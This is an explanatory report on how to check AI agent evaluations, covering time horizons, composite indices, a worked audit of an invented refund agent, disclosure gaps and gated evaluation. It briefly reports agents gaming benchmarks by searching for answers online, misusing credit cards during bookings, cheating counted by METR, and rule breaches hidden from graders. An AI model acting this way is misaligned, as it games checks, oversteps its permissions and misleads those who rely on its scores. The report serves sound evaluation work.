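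The trend in METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the individual horizons. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it often comes from a few attempts or an informed guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried that uncertainty through the analysis, and the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were consistently off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true value of a 10-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. The trend could also still be biased if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

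In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still growing exponentially and gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot. But models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon based on automatically checked programming tasks would not have revealed either weakness.

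The figure for a particular model can also depend heavily on how METR counts cheating, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Indices built from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, combines whole benchmarks instead of individual tasks. It fits a curve of the same general shape to the scores of many models:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and k is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. Two models can be compared without taking the same tests, because overlapping results from other models link the benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so only differences between models are meaningful.

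The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method for its Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average of scores on a set of tests. The average is easier to check by hand, but changing the tests changes what the index measures, so only scores from the same version of the index are comparable.

Both indices work best if most differences between models reflect one general ability. The six benchmarks that Sha and Zhao analyzed partly support this, since a single dimension accounted for about three-quarters of the variation between models. The remaining quarter could easily matter to someone who needs a model for a specialized job. A high score on either index isn't evidence that an agent asks before canceling a booking, unless the underlying tests check for that.

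### How to check a composite

The components have to be available, or there is nothing to check. With them, a reader can see whether one system is at least as good as the other on everything, in which case the weights don't matter. If each system wins on something, it is worth calculating the weight at which they tie. For two components, where the first system leads by x on one and trails by y on the other, the tie comes when the second component has a weight of:

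x / (x + y)

For agents A and B, this is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.45), or about 0.31. If reasonable people could choose a weight above or below it, the ranking reflects a value judgment. The reader should also try leaving out components that nearly duplicate each other and any that have the same value for every system.

The lowest component score usually deserves more attention than the average. It also helps to know what an agent that did nothing would score, because some components reward inactivity. Raghuvanshi and colleagues included such a baseline, which scored 0.000. A second baseline that was present in every period but never acted scored 0.100, all of it from the continuity component.

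Which component to look at also depends on the claim. The lowest score on a critical component matters most for a claim that an agent is ready to deploy, while the highest score on any dangerous ability matters for a claim that it is not dangerous. An agent that is excellent at hacking but very poor at everything else would have a low average, which could make it look safe.

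## Checking a published result: a worked example

Suppose a software supplier runs its agent once on each of 100 airline customer-service tasks, reports that the agent passed 80, and announces that it is ready to issue refunds unattended. (The supplier, the agent and every number in this example are invented.) Nobody would check a refund before the money is sent, so the claim holds only if the agent can process refunds, does so reliably and rarely causes serious harm.

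### The audit

An auditor gets the tasks, the logs and access to the supplier's agent, and first runs an agent that does nothing. It passes 12 tasks, all of which the supplier's agent also passed. Those 12 passes are no evidence of ability, so the auditor drops the tasks, leaving 68 passes on 88 tasks (77%). The dropped tasks were requests that the agent should refuse, so the remaining claim is only that the agent got the right result on 77% of the requests that call for a change. Anyone who wants it to handle refunds will need a separate test of its refusals.

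The auditor then examines the 20 failures and finds that five of the tasks were impossible. In one, for example, the answer key expects a refund to a card that isn't in the customer's profile. The auditor drops these five tasks too, which raises the score to 68 of 83 (82%). The claim the result still supports is that the agent got the right outcome on 82% of the possible tasks that call for a change.

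The logs of the 68 passes show that the agent broke a mandatory rule in 14 of them, such as the requirement to verify the customer's identity before opening the account. The grader could not detect these violations because the final database was correct every time. Excluding them leaves 54 passes out of 83 (65%), so the revised claim is that the agent completed 65% of these tasks within the rules on a single attempt.

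To test whether the agent is dependable, the auditor runs each of the 83 tasks four more times and checks all 415 runs against the same rules. The agent completed 33 tasks cleanly all five times, so its pass^5 with rule-following included is 40%. With only 83 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 50%. The only reliability claim the results support is that the agent dependably handles about two-fifths of such requests.

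Finally, the auditor searches all 415 runs for severe harm, such as sending a refund to a stranger, and finds none. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of severe harm at 3/415, or 0.7%. This limit is too low because runs of the same task are not independent. If the agent always behaved the same way on a given task, the limit would depend on the 83 tasks rather than the 415 runs, and would be 3/83, or 3.6%. For an airline that handles 1,000 requests a day, the two limits correspond to about 7 and 36 severe mistakes a day.

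### What the supplier can claim

The audit supports the capability claim that the agent can complete many airline requests within the rules. The audit does not support letting the agent issue refunds unattended, because the agent failed or broke a rule at least once on 50 of the 83 tasks, and the limit on severe harm is far too loose.

Many of the supplier's tasks may not involve refunds. Airline customer service also includes seat changes, baggage and name corrections, so perhaps only 20 of the 83 tasks involved a refund. An agent could do well overall and badly on the refund tasks.

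A better next test would focus on refunds, pair each request that qualifies with a nearly identical one that doesn't, include customers who argue, and vary the wording. The airline could also have the agent draft refunds for real customers while an employee approves each one. Every draft is then a new situation, which solves the problem of related runs. If the airline will tolerate at most one severe mistake per 1,000 refunds, it needs about 3,000 drafts in a row without one. A busy airline might collect these in days, but the sample should include a storm or a strike, when customers ask for different things. The airline should also slip in some drafts it knows are wrong, because employees who approve hundreds of good drafts may stop reading them.

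### Why the order matters

The score went from 80% to 77%, then up to 82%, then down to 65% and finally 40%. An auditor who looked only for reasons to lower it would have kept the five impossible tasks and reported 54 of 88 (61%) instead of 65%. A supplier that wanted a higher score could drop the impossible tasks, make no other changes and publish 80 of 95 (84%), while truthfully saying that it had corrected its benchmark.

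The order of the checks affects the count when one run has two problems. Suppose 3 of the 12 passes on tasks that required no action also broke a rule. An auditor who read the logs first would find 17 rule-breaking passes. Subtracting 17 and then 12 from 80 gives 51 instead of 54, because it removes three passes twice. Dropping faulty tasks before reading the logs avoids the double counting.

The auditor should work out which rules to check before repeating any runs. An agent that skips the identity check every time will pass the supplier's grader five times out of five, so repeating the tasks with that grader would make a consistent fault look like reliability. The auditor would also spend money repeating 17 tasks that don't belong in the score.

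The search for harm, however, should cover every run, including those on the dropped tasks. An agent that refunds the wrong customer has made a dangerous mistake, even if the task was impossible and so can't be used to measure ability.

### Warning signs and cheap checks

Readers can often spot a threat in a published report before anyone reruns the agent.

| Threat | Sign in a published report | Cheapest check | Claim that fails if the check finds a problem |
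|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | Nobody compared the grader with people | Read 20 passes and 20 fails | Any claim based on the score |
| Passes without the ability | No score for a do-nothing agent | Run one | The agent can do the task |
| Failures with other causes | No agent passes some tasks | Run the reference solution | The agent can't do the task |
| Scoring only the final result | The grader sees only the end state | Read some passing logs against the rules | The agent does the job properly |
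| Harm along the way | No count of harmful actions | Search every log for irreversible actions | The agent's mistakes are mild |
| Success that doesn't repeat | One run per task | Run each task five times | The agent is dependable |
| Overreading a clean safety test | "No incidents", with no number of situations | Divide 3 by the number of situations | Harm in use will be rare |
| Merging different evidence | A composite without its components | Find the weight at which the top two tie | One agent is better than another |

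Benchmark designers can do some of this before testing any agent. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), which tests general-purpose agents, each family of tasks has a reference solution that must succeed fully without any tool errors. Finishing immediately must not count as completion. The developers also wrote 147 negative controls, deliberately flawed attempts that must each fail on exactly the criterion they target.

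Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, recommend testing the evaluation before testing any model. In their example, described in PyTorchKR's Korean-language summary of the guide (2026), an agent has to measure defects in graphene by fitting curves to the peaks in a spectrum. They wrote a script that skipped the fitting and read off the peak heights. The script got the expected defect ratio on all eight tasks, so a grader that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks. They therefore added a check on the fitted values.

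The same example shows why failed runs need reading too. gpt-oss-120b failed 13 runs. In 11 of them it produced no output file, and in the other two its fit was wrong. The score did not distinguish between these cases, so someone who saw only the score might have concluded that the model was bad at fitting curves.

### How much published reports disclose

The invented auditor had all the information needed, but readers of real reports usually have much less. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe spending an afternoon on two SWE-bench Verified scores that differed by about ten points for nominally the same model. The two reports had used different scaffolds, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi couldn't determine which score to cite.

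They then reviewed the original papers for eight agent benchmarks and four older static ones, such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They checked whether each paper disclosed the exact benchmark and grader, the scaffold and environment, the model's settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. Each item scored 0 if absent, 0.5 if partial and 1 if fully disclosed. The mean score was 0.38 for the agent benchmarks and 0.66 for the static ones. None of the eight agent papers disclosed the cost of running the agents or identified its software environment precisely enough for someone else to confirm that they had the same one.

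The gap between the agent and static means comes from the four items that apply to both kinds of benchmark. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the agent mean is lower partly because static benchmarks skip the fifth item, since they have no scaffold or environment to disclose. But in their own table, removing that item lowers the agent mean slightly, to 0.36.

One person scored all twelve papers in a single pass, using only the abstract and code repository for two of them, OSWorld and MLE-bench. MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, got 0.30, but Zhu and colleagues gave it 92.3 out of 100 on the reporting part of their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, the highest of the ten benchmarks they assessed. Of the four benchmarks in both reviews, Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored WebArena highest, while Zhu's team scored it joint lowest. The two reviews assess different kinds of disclosure,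 so neither score is a general grade for openness. A low score also doesn't mean the work was careless, because the researchers may have done everything properly without writing it down.

The review covers papers that introduced benchmarks, but most people see scores in developers' later announcements. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) provides much broader evidence on those scores, drawing on about 102,000 results from 635 benchmarks of all kinds. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where a developer and an outside party had reported the same result, the developers supplied none of these settings and the outside parties supplied 16.6%. Some settings may have been lost between the original reports and the database, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

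For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers could rarely compare it with another. When several organizations reported the same measurement, their figures differed by more than 5% in about half of cases.

Repeated runs are uncommon as well. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined papers that use a judging model to compare AI systems, not just agents. About 20% reported any replication, and about 46% reported uncertainty. These percentages are approximate because a language model extracted the details and agreed with human checks about 88% of the time. Even so, readers of most of these papers could not have calculated a figure like the invented agent's 40%.

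### What guidance and the EU code ask for

In *How to Create a Benchmark* (December 2026), Steunebrink argues that tasks should have real business value, that domain experts should write or specify them, that they should be hard but not hopeless for the best current agents, and that results should include diagnostic information instead of only an average. Steunebrink also recommends trying out scoring rubrics with human judges and using control submissions, which are attempts whose correct verdict the designers already know.

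Diagnostic results would have helped with the supplier's report, since the 80% average did not show the 14 rule breaches. Involving domain experts should help too, because someone who has worked on an airline's refund desk knows which rules matter and what customers try.

The principle about difficulty suits some claims better than others. Hard tasks help distinguish leading agents, but most refund requests are routine. If designers remove every task that agents usually pass, the benchmark can't show whether an agent fails one routine request in 50 or one in 5,000. The airline needs to know that before it lets the agent work alone.

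The European Union has a more formal standard for the most capable models. The Safety and Security chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls for evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In the invented audit, the do-nothing agent and the impossible tasks raise questions of internal validity, and how closely the tasks resemble real refund requests is a question of external validity. Reproducibility requires another team to get consistent results with the same tasks, software and settings, which is impossible if the report omits them.

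The code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to its chairs' statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. The chapter concerns systemic risks from general-purpose models, so a supplier selling a refund agent to an airline wouldn't have to meet its standard. Developers who sign the code send the EU's AI Office a report on their evaluations before they put a model on the market, as the law firm BCLP explains. A regulator might therefore be able to carry out an audit that ordinary readers can't.

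Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate their models. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions. A developer is exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied, which depends partly on comparable benchmark performance. The second exemption is a weak point because one of the main reasons to use an outside evaluator is to find differences that don't show up in benchmark scores.

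### Reasons to keep logs private

Most of the audit would be easier if developers published their logs, and cost is not a very convincing reason to refuse. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan et al., 2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 a run, and shared every log. At that price, the auditor's 332 extra runs would cost about $610. Longer tasks cost more, but even at the $10 average of AISI's 50-million-token hacking runs, they would cost about $3,300. A developer that has already run its agent has paid most of the cost of producing the logs, although removing private information from them could take considerable work.

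Narayanan and colleagues also found behavior in the logs that was not visible in the scores. Some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task, and others had misused credit cards while booking flights.

Leakage is a better reason for caution. A log of a successful run contains both the task and a way to solve it, so publishing it could contaminate the next generation of models. Many evaluators respond by keeping their tests private. According to PyTorchKR's summary, Artificial Analysis disclosed in October that 60% of the latest version of its Intelligence Index rests on private test sets or withheld answers. Ghosh and colleagues point out that keeping a test private doesn't make it good. They propose protecting the tasks while publishing the harness, the scoring method and the reasons behind the task design. Readers could then see what the grader checks,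 but not whether an agent had broken a rule that the grader doesn't check.

Developers also want to protect trade secrets. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* argues that this is why they refuse to give outside evaluators deep access to their models. Evaluators also need to keep their private tests secret, because a developer that sees a test can train on it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect evaluators' privacy particularly badly.

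Gated access can address both problems. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a test in which a Google model answered an outsider's questions inside a sealed computing environment. The evaluators could not see the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and Google could not see the questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the answers either. The evaluation group AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, using unreleased prompts.

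This is a promising answer to leakage, but the pilot tested a small, older model on sets of prompts. An agent test would also need to run the tools, database and simulated customers inside the sealed environment. Deeper inspection of a model is further off. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes the underlying security technology as ready for use, but nobody has yet built and tested the part that would let evaluators examine a model's internal signals without exposing its weights.

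The public would still have to trust whoever got access, which seems acceptable if the evaluator is independent and publishes its counts. In the invented case, the supplier could itself publish the do-nothing agent's score, the number of tasks on which the reference solution failed, and the agent's successes on each task, without revealing any test items. The evaluator with access could then concentrate on the rule breaches and the search for harm, which require someone to read the logs.
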